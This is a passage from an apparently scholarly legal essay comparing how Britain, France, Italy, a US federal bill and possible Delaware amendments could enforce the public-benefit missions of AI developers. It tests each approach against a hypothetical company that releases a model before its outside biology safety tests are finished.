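A supporter of the initiative could answer that PBC status also has advantages for a company. It can attract employees and customers who care about the mission, and it lets the board turn down a high bid from a buyer it distrusts. US law treats organic food similarly, in that farmers don't have to call their apples organic, but those who do must follow rules that don't apply to conventional farmers. If a company drops its PBC status rather than submit a plan, the public also learns something useful about how much the mission meant to it.

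The comparison holds as long as the purpose is to make companies keep their word. Once the farmer removes the label, the problem is over because nobody is misled. But an AI model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous after its developer gives up PBC status.

Initiative 25-0033 mixed the two purposes. Its rules for approving a plan and checking that a company used its assets for its stated benefit would have enforced the company's own promise, so it was reasonable to apply them only to companies that had made one. Its requirements to help displaced workers and get approval for more capable models had a different basis. Anthropic's and OpenAI's stated missions do not specifically mention jobs, and an ordinary corporation's model can put a translator out of work just as easily. The objection to covering only companies that promised a public benefit is therefore much stronger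 for these requirements.

### Keeping companies from escaping

One answer is to cover former PBCs as well. The words "were incorporated" in the attorney general's summary might have covered them, although this may just be loose drafting. If a company remained subject to the commission for five years after giving up its PBC status, the $10 billion company would still owe between $100 million and $200 million in assessments over those years if its revenue stayed constant, so it would have less reason to give up its status quickly. The law would also need to cover the buyer if Larkfield sold its models to a new company with the same owners.

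But covering former PBCs would make it riskier to become one. A founder who knew that she could not leave the form for five years might choose an ordinary corporation at the start. It makes sense to cover former PBCs that have already raised money or recruited staff by appealing to their mission, but doing so does not encourage other companies to adopt a mission.

Another answer is to regulate AI developers regardless of corporate form, as Initiative 25-0034 would have done. It would have applied to a developer that did its main AI research in California or had at least 100 people working on advanced AI there. The developer also had to meet two of six size tests, such as a valuation above $10 billion, annual AI research spending above $500 million, or a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its systems had to be capable enough to pose a material risk. Larkfield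 could not have escaped by amending its charter or restructuring. To avoid the law, it would have had to move its researchers out of the state, which is far more expensive than holding a vote, and give 90 days' notice if it relocated its main AI research.

Measures of capability become outdated quickly. Until the commission wrote its own rules, 25-0034 counted a 20% improvement on any of several named tests as an expansion that required notice. A model that already answers 90% of a test's questions correctly cannot improve by 20%. The computing test would have covered some models that the 20% rule missed. The commission also had to update its criteria every year, but a developer could release several new models in that time.

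SB 53 already determines which AI developers it covers by their computing and revenue instead of their corporate form. In the summer of 2026, the legislature was considering a bill to create a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyzes the bill, which the state senate had approved by 31 votes to 7.

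However, rules based on size cannot enforce a particular company's mission. They have to impose the same minimum on Meta as on Anthropic, so they would protect Larkfield's free access for public health laboratories no better than SB 53 does.

A third approach is to reward companies that have better protections. Under 25-0034, a developer whose safety and other practices matched the best in the industry could have expanded a model's capabilities after 14 days' notice. Other developers would have had to give 45 days' notice, and the commission could have delayed them for up to 180 days if their plans were materially inadequate and a certified competitor had shown that better practices were feasible. These rules would have helped a board like Larkfield's, which shortened its tests under pressure from a competitor. But if every developer had tested its models badly, no competitor would have shown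 that better testing was feasible, and the commission could not have delayed any of them unless the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

California could combine these approaches by applying safety rules to every large developer. Public benefit corporations would have only three extra duties: to publish a specific plan, follow it and pay for an audit. Larkfield would then save very little by giving up its mission, and its competitor would face the same safety tests. The commission could no longer decide what Larkfield's mission requires, but it could still penalize the company for breaking promises it chose to make.

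## Public enforcement in Britain, France and Italy, and a US federal charter bill

Britain has had a public regulator for companies with a social purpose since 2005, two decades before Oldham proposed one for California. France lets a public prosecutor or any interested person ask a court to remove a company's mission label. Italy relies on its competition authority, which also enforces consumer law. In the US, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a federal charter that would have imposed a public benefit duty on every very large company. All four designs let people who aren't shareholders take action, but only some could change a company's conduct as well as its label.

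### Britain's community interest companies

A community interest company (CIC) is a limited company that has to work for the benefit of a community. Parliament created the form in Part 2 of the *Companies (Audit, Investigations and Community Enterprise) Act 2004*. Before a company can become a CIC, the Regulator of Community Interest Companies, whom a government minister appoints, decides whether the company will satisfy the "community interest test". In Delaware, founders can simply declare their company a PBC.

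A company passes the test if a reasonable person "might consider" that its activities benefit the community, which can be a group of people anywhere in the world. One reasonable opinion in the company's favor is enough, as it is under the sound-judgment condition in Delaware's safe harbor. An AI developer that promised to benefit humanity would probably pass.

The asset lock is much stricter. A CIC may not distribute its assets to its members except as regulations allow. The regulations let a CIC with shareholders pay out at most 35% of its distributable profits as dividends, and it must keep the rest for its work. A CIC that closes must pay its creditors, then return what shareholders originally paid for their shares, and then give any surplus to a charity or another company with an asset lock.

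The directors must also write a report each year on what the company did and what it paid them. They file it with the registrar of companies, which makes it public and sends a copy to the regulator. The CIC Regulator's *Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025) records fees for 23,202 of these reports, equal to 71% of the number of companies on the register at the start of the year. Some of the others had closed or were too new to owe a report, so the compliance rate was probably higher. Murray found a compliance rate of 8% among early American benefit corporations.

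If something goes wrong at a CIC, the regulator can:

- investigate the company or order an audit of its accounts;
- sue in the company's name, for example to recover money from a director;
- appoint a director whom the company cannot remove, or suspend or remove an existing one;
- appoint a manager to take over some or all of the directors' functions;
- take charge of the company's property, or forbid payments and transactions without consent;
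- ask a court to wind the company up.

The regulator can use its powers over directors, managers and property only if there is misconduct or mismanagement, a need to protect the company's property, a failure of the community interest test, or no activity toward the company's stated community aims. Even then, it may go only as far as necessary to maintain confidence in CICs, and the company or director can appeal.

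Larkfield, the imaginary developer, cut its outside safety testing from 41 days to nine because a competitor was about to release a similar model. If Larkfield were a CIC, the regulator could treat this as mismanagement and appoint a manager to decide whether to release the model. The regulator could also forbid Larkfield from signing new contracts for the model without consent. A Delaware stockholder could hardly obtain anything similar before the release. But Larkfield's directors could reply that they had studied the risks and made a reasonable choice, and "mismanagement" does not obviously cover a careful decision that the regulator dislikes.

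A CIC cannot become an ordinary company. It can close or become a charity, and the act would also let it become a type of cooperative or community society if the government made regulations for this. Under this rule, xAI's shareholders could not have voted to drop the company's public benefit. But xAI could still have sold its models to an ordinary company at full market value, because the asset lock protects the value of a CIC's property, not the property itself. The proceeds would have stayed committed to xAI's mission, but the buyer would not have had to use the models for that mission.

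### A regulator that does not investigate

At the end of March 2025 there were 37,081 community interest companies (CICs). The CIC Regulator reported that during the year it had received 36 complaints, opened no formal investigations and taken charge of no property. Preston (2026), in *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog*, found similar statements in earlier annual reports. The 2022–23 report called the absence of investigations "a fantastic achievement".

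Other bodies kept finding problems at CICs. The Fundraising Regulator, which oversees charitable fundraising, received 73 complaints about CICs in the year to August 2025, twice as many as the CIC Regulator received in its own reporting year. It later found that two CICs had collected money without the right licenses and put undue pressure on the public, according to Civil Society's *Code breaches found at two CICs over licenses and fundraiser behaviour* (2026). Their director never answered the Fundraising Regulator's messages. A power to suspend directors would be useful in such a case.

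Preston thinks the number of complaints is low probably because the public does not know the CIC Regulator exists. The office may settle some complaints informally, and it refuses to say whether it is investigating a particular company, so the record does not prove that it never acts. But it spent only £380,212 in the year, about £10 per company. The regulator, Andy King, is also chief executive of Companies House, the national company registry, and nine of his colleagues there help him. In March 2025 the government announced plans to merge the office into Companies House to cut costs for businesses, according to Enterprise Nation's *Government proposes merging Community Interest Companies regulator with Companies House* (2025).

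Light regulation makes sense for most of these companies. One featured in the CIC Regulator's annual report teaches people in a small English town to mend toasters and lamps, and a formal investigation might cost more than such a group spends in years. The British record is therefore weak evidence of how a well-funded regulator would treat a single AI developer. It is better evidence that a legislature can grant a regulator extensive powers without providing the staff time to use them.

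### France's société à mission

France created the *société à mission*, or company with a mission, in a 2019 business law, the PACTE law. An existing company can add this status, like PBC status in Delaware. The company writes a general purpose and a set of social and environmental objectives into its articles, the French equivalent of a charter. According to the trade union confederation CFDT (2021), the number of these companies grew from 88 at the end of 2020 to more than 200 by July 2021. It has risen considerably since.

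Two bodies check the company's progress. One is a mission committee, separate from the board, with at least one employee member. It can carry out any check it considers appropriate and obtain any document it needs to monitor the mission, according to a translation of the commercial code by the legal website French Business Law. The committee's annual report goes to the shareholders' meeting, and the lawyers Yang Paya and Ziane (2021) consider it public for that reason, even if the company does not publish it. Companies with fewer than 50 employees can appoint one person instead of a committee.

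The other is an independent body, which must be accredited by France's national accreditation committee under a decree in the Journal officiel (2020). It makes its first check within 18 months, or 24 for small companies, and then at least every two years, though a company with fewer than 50 permanent employees can ask for a three-year gap. Under French Business Law's *Article A210-1*, the inspectors read the company's documents, question the mission committee and, where necessary, visit the company's sites. They then give an opinion on whether the company has respected its objectives. This check is far more demanding than the American model act, which lets a company score itself against a third party's standard.

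If the opinion is that the company failed to respect even one objective, or if the company does not meet the conditions for the status, the public prosecutor or "any interested person" can go to court. Under French Business Law's *Article L210-11*, the court's president can order the company to remove the words *société à mission* from all its documents and websites, and can add a penalty that grows until the company complies. In *Amendement no 2422*, the members of parliament Dubost and Lescure had proposed that a court could act only if the mission committee had neglected its monitoring for two years in a row. The final version also covers companies whose committees work properly but whose objectives go unmet.

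Suppose Larkfield were French and its articles promised outside testers at least 30 days with each major model. The inspectors would compare the dates and find that the testers had only nine days with the October model. A safety organization could then ask the court to order the removal of Larkfield's label, though it would have to persuade the court that it counted as an interested person. The October model would remain on sale, and nobody would have to test it again. The promise would stay in the articles, because the court's order covers only the label. French company law makes directors liable for breaching a company's articles, so shareholders might have a separate claim.

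No French court is known to have removed a *société à mission* label. The closest case concerns a different label, for businesses in the "social and solidarity economy". In April 2023, at the request of the regional body for that sector, a judge at the commercial court in Bobigny, near Paris, reviewed a company that used the label and found that it did not meet the legal requirements. He gave the company a month to comply and told the registry to delete the label if it did not. The procedure was quick and inexpensive compared with a Delaware stockholder suit, but the judge was deciding whether the company qualified for the label, which is easier than deciding whether it had kept a promise.

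Bouteille (2021), in *Les innovations de la Loi Pacte sur le régime de la sanction*, suggests that public criticism could have a considerable effect, because consumers might stop buying from a company that broke its promises. This is plausible for a company like Danone, the food group, which adopted the status in 2020 and whose yogurt buyers can easily switch brands. A business that has built its software around one AI developer's model would find it harder to switch, and might care more about price and performance than about a label.

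Danone's status as a *société à mission* did not protect Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed the mission. In March 2021 the board dismissed him after activist funds complained about the company's financial performance. The dismissal broke no rule of the *société à mission*, and the mission committee had no vote on it.

### Italy's società benefit

Italy added the *società benefit* to its company law through its 2016 budget law (Law 208 of 2015). The company names one or more "common benefits" in its articles, and its directors must balance them against the interests of shareholders and others the business affects. The company must also appoint someone responsible for the common benefit. Each year it publishes a report with its objectives, an assessment against an outside standard and its plans for the next year. A director who fails to balance these interests may breach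 the duties in Italy's civil code, but it is mainly the company and its shareholders who can bring that claim.

The Italian Competition Authority is responsible for public enforcement against a *società benefit* that does not pursue its common benefit, under the rules on misleading advertising and the consumer code. It can investigate without a complaint, order a company to stop an unfair practice and fine it up to €10 million in an ordinary case. The maximum fine would be 0.1% of a year's revenue for a company with annual revenue of €10 billion.

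The law does not make clear what the authority has to prove. On one reading, failing to pursue the common benefit is enough, because the company's status is itself a promise to consumers. On another, the authority must also show that the company misled customers in a way that could affect what they bought. The second reading fits the consumer code better and would make the duty much narrower. For example, a developer that quietly cut free access for public health laboratories might not have misled any paying customers.

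The authority is not known to have penalized any company for failing to pursue its common benefit. Rocca and colleagues, who surveyed Italian benefit companies, recommended inspections and penalties, which suggests that they saw too little of either. The Italian legislature gave the authority this task without extra funding, so a weak record is not surprising.

The authority has been more active in enforcing consumer law in general. In June 2025 it opened an investigation into DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, over whether it warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. The authority could do this even though DeepSeek is not a *società benefit*, which raises the question of how much the special status adds.

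### The Accountable Capitalism Act

Warren introduced the Accountable Capitalism Act in August 2018. It would have required every American corporation or limited liability company with more than $1 billion in yearly gross receipts to obtain a federal charter from a new office in the Department of Commerce. These companies would have had to pursue a "general public benefit" like the one in the model act, and their directors would have had to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of employees, customers and others.

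The bill had several advantages over California's initiative. It would have covered Meta and Google as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, which both take in far more than $1 billion. A company could not have avoided the duty by dropping PBC status or moving from Delaware to Nevada. The internal affairs rule would not have blocked the bill, because Congress can override state corporation law.

A state attorney general could have asked the federal office to revoke a company's charter. The office could have agreed only if the company had engaged in repeated and egregious illegal conduct that caused significant harm and had not taken meaningful steps to address the causes. The revocation would have taken effect a year later, giving the company time to ask Congress to save it.

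These conditions are strict. An attorney general who cited the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would have had to show a pattern of illegal conduct, and OpenAI could have replied that it had since strengthened its safeguards. Releasing a dangerous model would not have justified revocation if the release broke no law. Like Delaware's power to revoke a charter, the remedy is also so severe that officials would hesitate to use it.

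The bill's requirement that employees elect at least 40% of the directors, or four members of a nine-person board, might have had more influence on products. Engineers who thought a safety test was too short would have had representatives on the board when it discussed the test. But employees at AI developers often own valuable stock, so they may not want a delay either. The requirement would also have conflicted with the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint all of OpenAI Group's directors.

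Warren has reintroduced the bill, but neither chamber of Congress has voted on it, so nobody can know how often attorneys general would have used it.

### Reaching a decision about a product

| | Britain: CIC | France: société à mission | Italy: società benefit | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | A dedicated regulator | A court, at the request of the prosecutor or any interested person | The competition authority | A federal office, at the request of a state attorney general |
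| What triggers action | Mismanagement, a threat to property, or neglect of the community purpose | An unmet objective or condition | Failure to pursue the common benefit, perhaps only if it misleads consumers | Repeated, egregious illegal conduct |
| Main remedies | Control over directors, property and transactions | Removal of the label | Fines and orders to stop | Loss of the charter |
| Known use | No formal investigation in 2024–25 | No known removal | No known penalty | Never enacted |
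| Could it stop the release of a model? | Yes, on paper | No | Only indirectly | No |

Only the British regulator could directly overrule a decision about how a company develops or sells its product. The French court can act only on the label, although the inspectors may examine the product closely in forming their opinion. Italy's authority acts on what a company tells its customers. If Larkfield advertised 30 days of outside testing and provided nine, the authority could order it to stop making the claim. Larkfield could then either lengthen the tests or delete the claim from its website.

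Removing the label is a useful remedy when a company attracts customers by calling itself mission-driven and then abandons its mission. The company should lose that advantage, and a judge can order the removal without deciding how to run the business. The more a remedy interferes with the product, the more the person imposing it needs to know about the product. A British official who appointed a manager to decide whether to release Larkfield's October model would be responsible for a judgment about biological risk that no one in an office of ten part-time staff is likely to be qualified to make.

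### Companies the size of AI developers

The asset lock would be the hardest feature to copy. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its offering from investors who expect to share in all its future profits. If it could pay out only 35% of them, it would have raised far less and might not have been able to afford the computing power it needs. OpenAI capped its investors' profits from 2019 but removed the cap in its restructuring. A developer that does not need outside capital could accept a lock, but every developer of the most advanced models needs it.

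A legislature could adopt Britain's restriction on leaving the legal form without adopting its dividend limit. For a large AI developer, the restriction would also have to cover sales of models and computing contracts. Otherwise, the company could transfer its business to a new owner that is not bound by the mission.

Britain's intermediate powers would suit a large company better than the all-or-nothing remedy in Warren's bill. A regulator could require consent for one contract, or suspend one director, while the rest of the business carried on. But the CIC Regulator's income works out at £15 for each application and annual report, too little to pay for an hour of an AI safety expert's time. Overseeing a few very large developers would require a charge based on their revenue, as in California's failed initiative, and staff who could test the models themselves.

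France's independent check could transfer with fewer changes, because it leaves decisions to the board and gives outsiders reliable information about them. But a two-year interval between checks is too long. Larkfield released two major models in 19 months, so an inspector might not examine the shortened test until long after customers had started using the model. A check after each major release would fit the industry better. Inspectors would also need access to the models, with protection for trade secrets, and the company's objectives would have to be specific enough for inspectors to tell whether it had met them.

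The French penalty would work differently in Delaware if a court removed a company's PBC status rather than just its label. The directors of a developer that had neglected its mission would then no longer have a duty to weigh the public benefit, and in a sale of the company they would again have to seek the best price for stockholders.

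## Proposals to amend Delaware's statute for AI developers

Britain, France and Italy each let someone other than a shareholder act when a company neglects its mission. To do the same, Delaware would have to amend its PBC provisions, mainly sections 365 to 367. No bill before its legislature appears to propose this. The proposals come from scholars, advocates and commentators, and few include draft wording.

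### The proposals so far

In *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* (2025), Christopher Marquis, a management professor at Cambridge, proposes the longest list of changes. He argues that states should make PBCs write specific, time-bound and quantifiable goals into their governing documents and tie bonuses and promotions to those goals. Boards would include experts on AI safety and ethics, a chief ethics officer could halt a product, and independent experts would audit a detailed public report each year. Marquis calls stockholder suits "a hollow remedy" because the harms of AI are often long-term and fall mostly on people other than stockholders, but he does not propose letting those people sue.

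Fan and Nguyen propose that state law require every AI start-up to have a board committee on AI safety, with three independent directors who are experts in the subject. The committee would be responsible for safety audits much as a listed company's audit committee is responsible for its accounts. Because the rule would also cover ordinary corporations, Delaware would have to put it in the general part of its corporation law.

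The main proposal for public enforcement predates the current debate about AI. In *"Profit, People, Planet" Perverted*, Hacker (2016) argues that state attorneys general should oversee whether benefit corporations create the public benefits they promise. The model for a mission-first duty comes from OpenAI's restructuring, and Not For Private Gain (2026) considers that duty the restructuring's most important concession. It binds only OpenAI's directors, so the legislature would have to add a similar duty to section 365 to bind the directors of other PBCs.

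These ideas suggest four changes to the statute. The wording below is only an illustration, and none of these writers proposed it.

| Change | Sections | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Standing for the attorney general | 367 | "The Attorney General may bring an action to enforce § 365(a) without owning shares or making a demand on the board." |
| Standing for a representative | 365(b), 367 | "The certificate of incorporation shall name a person to represent the beneficiaries. That person may bring an action to enforce § 365(a) without owning shares." |
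| Measurable goals | 362, 366 | "The certificate of incorporation shall state a measurable goal for each public benefit. The corporation shall publish an audited account of its progress every year." |
| Mission first, with approval to leave | 365, and a new section on leaving | "In a decision about safety, directors shall not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders." "A corporation may give up PBC status only with the approval of two-thirds of its voting stock and of the Court of Chancery." |

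### A release before the safety tests are finished

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary AI developer, is publicly listed, with one billion shares trading at $200 each. Its directors meet to decide whether to release a new model. The head of safety tells them that an outside laboratory has scored the model's answers to only 800 of 2,000 dangerous biology requests. Six of those answers (0.75%) were useful, which is below the company's 1% limit. But the laboratory has left the most advanced requests until last and needs six more weeks to finish.

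The head of sales says that waiting would cost $600 million, because a competitor is about to release a similar model. The directors ask a few questions, none about the remaining requests, and vote to release the model the following Monday. They own Larkfield stock but have no other personal interest in the release. Six weeks later, the laboratory finds 66 useful answers among the other 1,200, which brings the overall rate to 3.6%.

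Under present law, stockholders could sue over the board's balancing if they held stock at the time of the vote and together owned at least 10,000 shares, worth $2 million, when they filed. They would then have to plead facts that defeat the safe harbor. The directors' stock does not count as a conflict. Cook applied a waste test in *Drakes Landing*, and a release that earns $600 million is not waste.

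The stockholders' remaining argument is that the board was uninformed. Larkfield's lawyers would say the directors knew exactly what was missing and chose to accept the risk. The stockholders would answer that directors are not informed about a model's dangers if they know the most important results are six weeks away and don't ask what those results will cover.

The stockholders' argument is reasonable, but they would probably have to show gross negligence. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the best-known Delaware case in which directors lost on that ground, the directors approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement or getting a valuation. Larkfield's board heard a safety report and discussed it, so the stockholders would probably lose.

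The rule against damages can also obstruct a suit that asks only for an injunction. In a derivative suit, stockholders must first ask the board to act unless at least half the directors have a personal interest in the matter, lack independence from someone who does, or face a substantial likelihood of liability. Section 365(c) and the usual charter clause protect Larkfield's directors from damages, so a court could well decide that they face no such likelihood. The stockholders would then have to ask the same board that approved the release.

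If the stockholders won, a judge could order Larkfield to finish the tests. Unless users had already downloaded the model, the judge could also order Larkfield to suspend access until its board had considered the results.

A stockholder with one share could instead claim that directors acted in bad faith by making no effort to oversee a central safety risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a claim against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose board had no system for monitoring food safety before contaminated ice cream killed three people. The claim does not depend on the balancing duty, so the ownership threshold probably would not apply. But Larkfield had a system, and it produced the warning that the board discussed. Directors who never heard about safety tests would be more exposed to this claim than directors who heard about them and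 went ahead.

### Letting the attorney general sue

Hacker argues that a benefit corporation, like a charity, promises something to the public but has no public official to enforce the promise. He proposes that attorneys general enforce it, under a system modeled partly on Britain's community interest companies.

He is mainly concerned about sham benefit corporations that charge more to customers who want to buy from ethical businesses. An attorney general could prove such a case by showing that the company did nothing for its stated cause. A case against Larkfield would be harder to prove because it ran real tests, but released the model before they were complete.

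If Delaware's attorney general could sue, she would not need to own Larkfield stock or make a request to the board, and she would have no investment that could lose value if she won. This power would matter most at private companies. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, explains that venture capital firms hardly ever sue founders, because other founders might then refuse their money. Disputes reach court mainly when a new financing or a sale would wipe out some investors, as in *Drakes Landing*. Weiss doubts that stockholders would sue over an everyday product decision.

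The attorney general would still have to prove the same things about the board that a stockholder must, unless she could avoid the safe harbor. The safe harbor in the Delaware Code provides that directors who meet its conditions satisfy their "fiduciary duties to stockholders and the corporation". She could argue that section 365(a) also imposes a separate statutory duty on the board, and that the safe harbor does not cover a public suit to enforce it. Larkfield would reply that directors would then face a stricter test whenever a public official sued. A judge might well agree with Larkfield, so an amendment should settle the point.

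She would also need the power to demand documents before suing. Stockholders could inspect the minutes, but without that power she might never learn about the unfinished tests. The legislature would then have to decide which remedies she could win. The Massachusetts General Court's *Benefit enforcement proceeding* rule, like the model act, bars money damages against the company. If Delaware allowed only court orders, Larkfield could keep the $600 million it had gained by releasing the model early. A civil penalty of that size would remove the financial reason to do so.

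### Standing for beneficiaries or their representative

Another option is to give the right to sue to the people a company promises to help, since a public official may be too busy or too cautious to sue. *To B or not to B* (2017), a law journal note, considers a theory giving standing to a single group of stakeholders and places it among the proposals that fail to protect them.

If a company promises meals for schoolchildren, the law could plausibly give their parents the right to sue. Larkfield promises safe AI for humanity, so giving only one group that right would be arbitrary, and letting everyone sue would invite lawsuits both for and against the same release.

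A named representative would avoid some of these problems. Larkfield's charter could appoint a nonprofit that specializes in biological risks, and the amended section 367 would let the nonprofit sue without owning stock. If Larkfield had to send it the board's safety papers, the nonprofit could ask for an injunction between the vote and the Monday release. It would still face the safe harbor, but a judge may be more willing to grant a short delay while an important test is unfinished than to order a recall of the model months later.

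Larkfield has a reason to choose a friendly nonprofit as the representative, or one that depends on its donations. To guard against this, the Court of Chancery could approve the appointment and make Larkfield pay a fixed annual fee, which the company could not reduce after a dispute. But a representative chosen for its knowledge of biology might know little about Larkfield's other promises, such as free access for public health laboratories.

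A company that wants this kind of outside check may not need new legislation. Weiss points to section 122(18), which allows a corporation to agree by contract with stockholders to get someone's approval before taking specified actions. Larkfield could sell a few shares to the nonprofit and agree not to release a major model without the nonprofit's consent. If Larkfield broke the agreement, the nonprofit could sue for breach of contract. It would not have to prove that Larkfield's directors failed to balance competing interests, so neither the ownership threshold nor the safe harbor should apply.

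Weiss cautions that courts have not yet tested such agreements in these circumstances, and that other investors might claim the directors breached their duties by signing one. PBC directors would have a stronger defense than most, since the statute requires them to consider more than profit. The larger drawback is that a careless company would never offer such a contract.

### Measurable goals in the charter

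Marquis writes that Delaware does not require companies to put their public benefit into practice through measurable standards. He slightly overstates the gap, because section 366 already requires standards, though it lets the board choose them. He proposes moving the goals into documents that the board cannot rewrite alone. An amended section 362 could require companies to include these goals in their charters.

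The effect on a lawsuit depends on how Larkfield words its goal. Consider three versions:

- "Larkfield will promote thorough safety testing."
- "By 2028, Larkfield's models will give useful answers to fewer than 1% of prohibited biology requests."
- "Larkfield will not release a major model until an outside laboratory has completed its biology tests."

The vague promise would hardly help a plaintiff. The 1% target would make Larkfield's failure easy to see, since the model scored 3.6%, but missing a target is not necessarily a breach of duty. Larkfield could explain the failure in its report and say that it had tried to meet the target.

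The rule against early release would change the case, because directors have no authority to break a prohibition in the charter, even after careful discussion. A stockholder would need to show only that the laboratory had 1,200 requests left when Larkfield released the model. She could argue that she was enforcing the charter rather than the balancing duty, and therefore that she needed only one share to sue and the safe harbor did not apply. If she learned of the release shortly beforehand, she could ask a court to stop it.

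A fixed rule might delay a safer replacement if Larkfield discovered a dangerous flaw in its existing model. If the laboratory went out of business or its test became too easy, Larkfield would need a stockholder vote to change the charter. Larkfield could reduce these problems by requiring a completed outside test in the charter and leaving the choice of test to a published policy, with an exception for urgent security fixes, but it could also exploit any exception.

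A company required to set measurable goals could still choose ones that don't constrain it. Larkfield's founders, for example, might set a target for free school accounts that the company could easily meet. The legislature could require an AI developer's goals to cover the main dangers of its models, but it would then be writing safety regulation into corporation law.

### Putting the mission first in safety decisions

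If Larkfield's directors had a mission-first duty like OpenAI's, the minutes of their meeting would become evidence against them, because the minutes record the head of sales's warning about losing $600 million. A stockholder or attorney general could allege that the board had considered an interest that the duty barred it from considering.

The duty would be as easy to evade as OpenAI's, because a company's head of sales could stay silent about revenue and instead warn that a less careful competitor would gain users. The duty would therefore work best alongside a requirement to finish specified tests.

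Fan and Nguyen's proposed committee would help with a different weakness in Larkfield's process. None of Larkfield's directors asked what the remaining 1,200 requests covered, but three safety experts probably would have. The committee could have recommended waiting, and the board would have needed a reason to reject that advice. But the committee would mainly advise the board, so Larkfield's other directors could still overrule it. Anthropic's safety and risk committee would not meet the proposed standard because it consists of a drug company executive and a former White House official.

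Some scholars think mission-first control is itself dangerous. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that the guardians of OpenAI's mission almost wiped out its investors and may well have made the company less safe. For example, after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, according to Fan and Nguyen. Had they gone, OpenAI's work would have continued under directors with no duty to its mission.

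*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* identifies only one earlier use of such guardians, at Ben & Jerry's under Unilever's ownership, and describes it as a failure. A single case at an ice cream company is weak evidence about AI developers. The warning about employees is more persuasive, because a board loses control over what its staff build if they leave. But it applies less to Larkfield's decision, since few engineers would resign over a six-week delay.

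A mission-first duty also needs a limit on giving up PBC status, or Larkfield could drop that status before a difficult release. The illustrative amendment would restore the two-thirds shareholder vote that Delaware repealed in 2020 and also require a court's approval. The judge could consider whether the company had raised money or recruited staff by appealing to its mission, and could make it finish its tests before giving up the status. The rule would have to cover mergers and reincorporation in another state, or Larkfield could avoid it by merging into an ordinary corporation.

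A company that gives up its PBC status should also have to announce it. Even Marquis, writing on this subject in July 2025, described xAI as a PBC after it had dropped that status.

### Why the safe harbor matters more than standing

If Delaware changed only section 367, more people could sue Larkfield, but most would lose because the board heard about the missing tests, had no conflict that the statute recognizes and got something valuable in return. The same defense would apply whether the plaintiff was a pension fund, the attorney general or a nonprofit.

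Goldblatt argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that Delaware's safe harbor for directors of public benefit corporations (PBCs) suits OpenAI badly. The legislature designed the PBC for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, and it meant the safe harbor to protect directors who gave up some profit. OpenAI started with a mission and adopted the form to pursue profit, so the same rules now protect its directors from damages when they move away from the mission, even though those decisions most need checking.

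A modest amendment to section 365(b) could define an informed decision. For example, it could require directors to consider "all material information reasonably available about each interest" they must balance (illustrative wording) and, if they did not wait for an important test result due soon, to record why. This change would rule out the reading of *Drakes Landing* under which a board could study revenue, ignore safety and still count as informed. The table compares Larkfield's likely position before and after the change.

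| Basis of the suit | With the present safe harbor | With the stricter definition |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholders with $2 million in shares | They probably lose | They have a serious claim, if they can avoid making a request to the board |
| Attorney general's standing | She probably loses, unless the safe harbor does not cover public suits | She has a serious claim and needs no request to the board |
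| Representative's standing | It probably loses, but can sue sooner | It could win a delay before the release |
| Charter rule against early release | The plaintiff probably wins | No important change |
| Mission-first duty | Uncertain, since the safe harbor refers to decisions that involve balancing | Both the sales warning and the unasked question count against the board |

The stricter definition would still govern only how the board decides. Larkfield's directors could wait six weeks, read that the model had failed its test, and release it anyway with a written explanation. For courts to review that decision, the legislature would have to let judges ask whether the balance the board struck was reasonable, as Cook suggested they might when a PBC is sold.

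Directors would object that the stricter review lets courts judge them in hindsight. A judge who knows that the final score was 3.6% may struggle to see how reasonable 0.75% looked on the day of the vote. The legislature could limit the stricter review to releases that might cause mass casualties, and let courts issue orders but not award damages. Directors would then risk an embarrassing delay, but they wouldn't have to pay damages out of their savings.

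### Politics and expertise

An article in Lawfare calls it "a key flaw" that a decision as important as OpenAI's restructuring depended on two attorneys general. Letting attorneys general enforce every PBC's mission would give them much more influence. One who wanted to become governor could sue Larkfield over its chatbot's answers on abortion, claim that the answers harmed humanity, and drop the case if the company changed them. Delaware's attorney general is also elected by a state of about a million people, but would be enforcing a promise to everyone in the world.

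The attorney general would have to persuade a court, which offers some protection. The law could also limit her authority to physical safety and require a judge to approve any settlement in public. She could still use the threat of an investigation to win private concessions, and that threat may be enough to influence a company about to sell shares. Leaving the power with large stockholders would not make it neutral either, because they have their own financial interests and voters cannot remove them.

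Judges may also lack the knowledge to second-guess safety decisions. Weiss distinguishes directors who put profit ahead of safety from directors who honestly fail to understand a danger, and he warns that outsiders with no financial stake may understand the technology less well than insiders. A Court of Chancery judge would have the same disadvantage and less time to learn about the technology.

How much a judge's lack of scientific expertise matters depends on what the law asks her to decide. She needs no biology to determine whether the laboratory had finished or whether the board asked about the missing requests. She would need much more expertise to decide whether a 3.6% failure rate was acceptable, or whether waiting would help a more dangerous competitor. Delaware judges already hear rival experts disagree about what companies are worth, and could appoint their own expert. That supports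 giving courts the narrower questions, but it doesn't show that they would answer the wider ones well.

### Investors, other states and Delaware's own interests

Weiss also argues that unusual governance makes investors demand a lower share price or put their money elsewhere. A venture capital firm meets dozens of companies for each investment it makes, so a start-up loses out if its structure takes too long to understand. He thinks the PBC form causes little trouble now partly because it constrains directors so little. Stronger enforcement would probably make it harder for PBCs to raise money, and society could lose useful products as well as dangerous ones.

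He accepts that famous companies can still raise money on unusual terms. Anthropic raised $81 billion after warning investors that its mission might cost them money, although they knew that outsiders could hardly enforce it. The delay would have cost Larkfield $600 million in sales, or 0.3% of its $200 billion market value. Investors could tolerate an occasional loss of that size but would worry more about a lawsuit that stopped a release for a year, so a court would need strict deadlines. Limiting the amendments to very large developers would spare ordinary start-ups, though early investors would still consider what might happen if their company grew.

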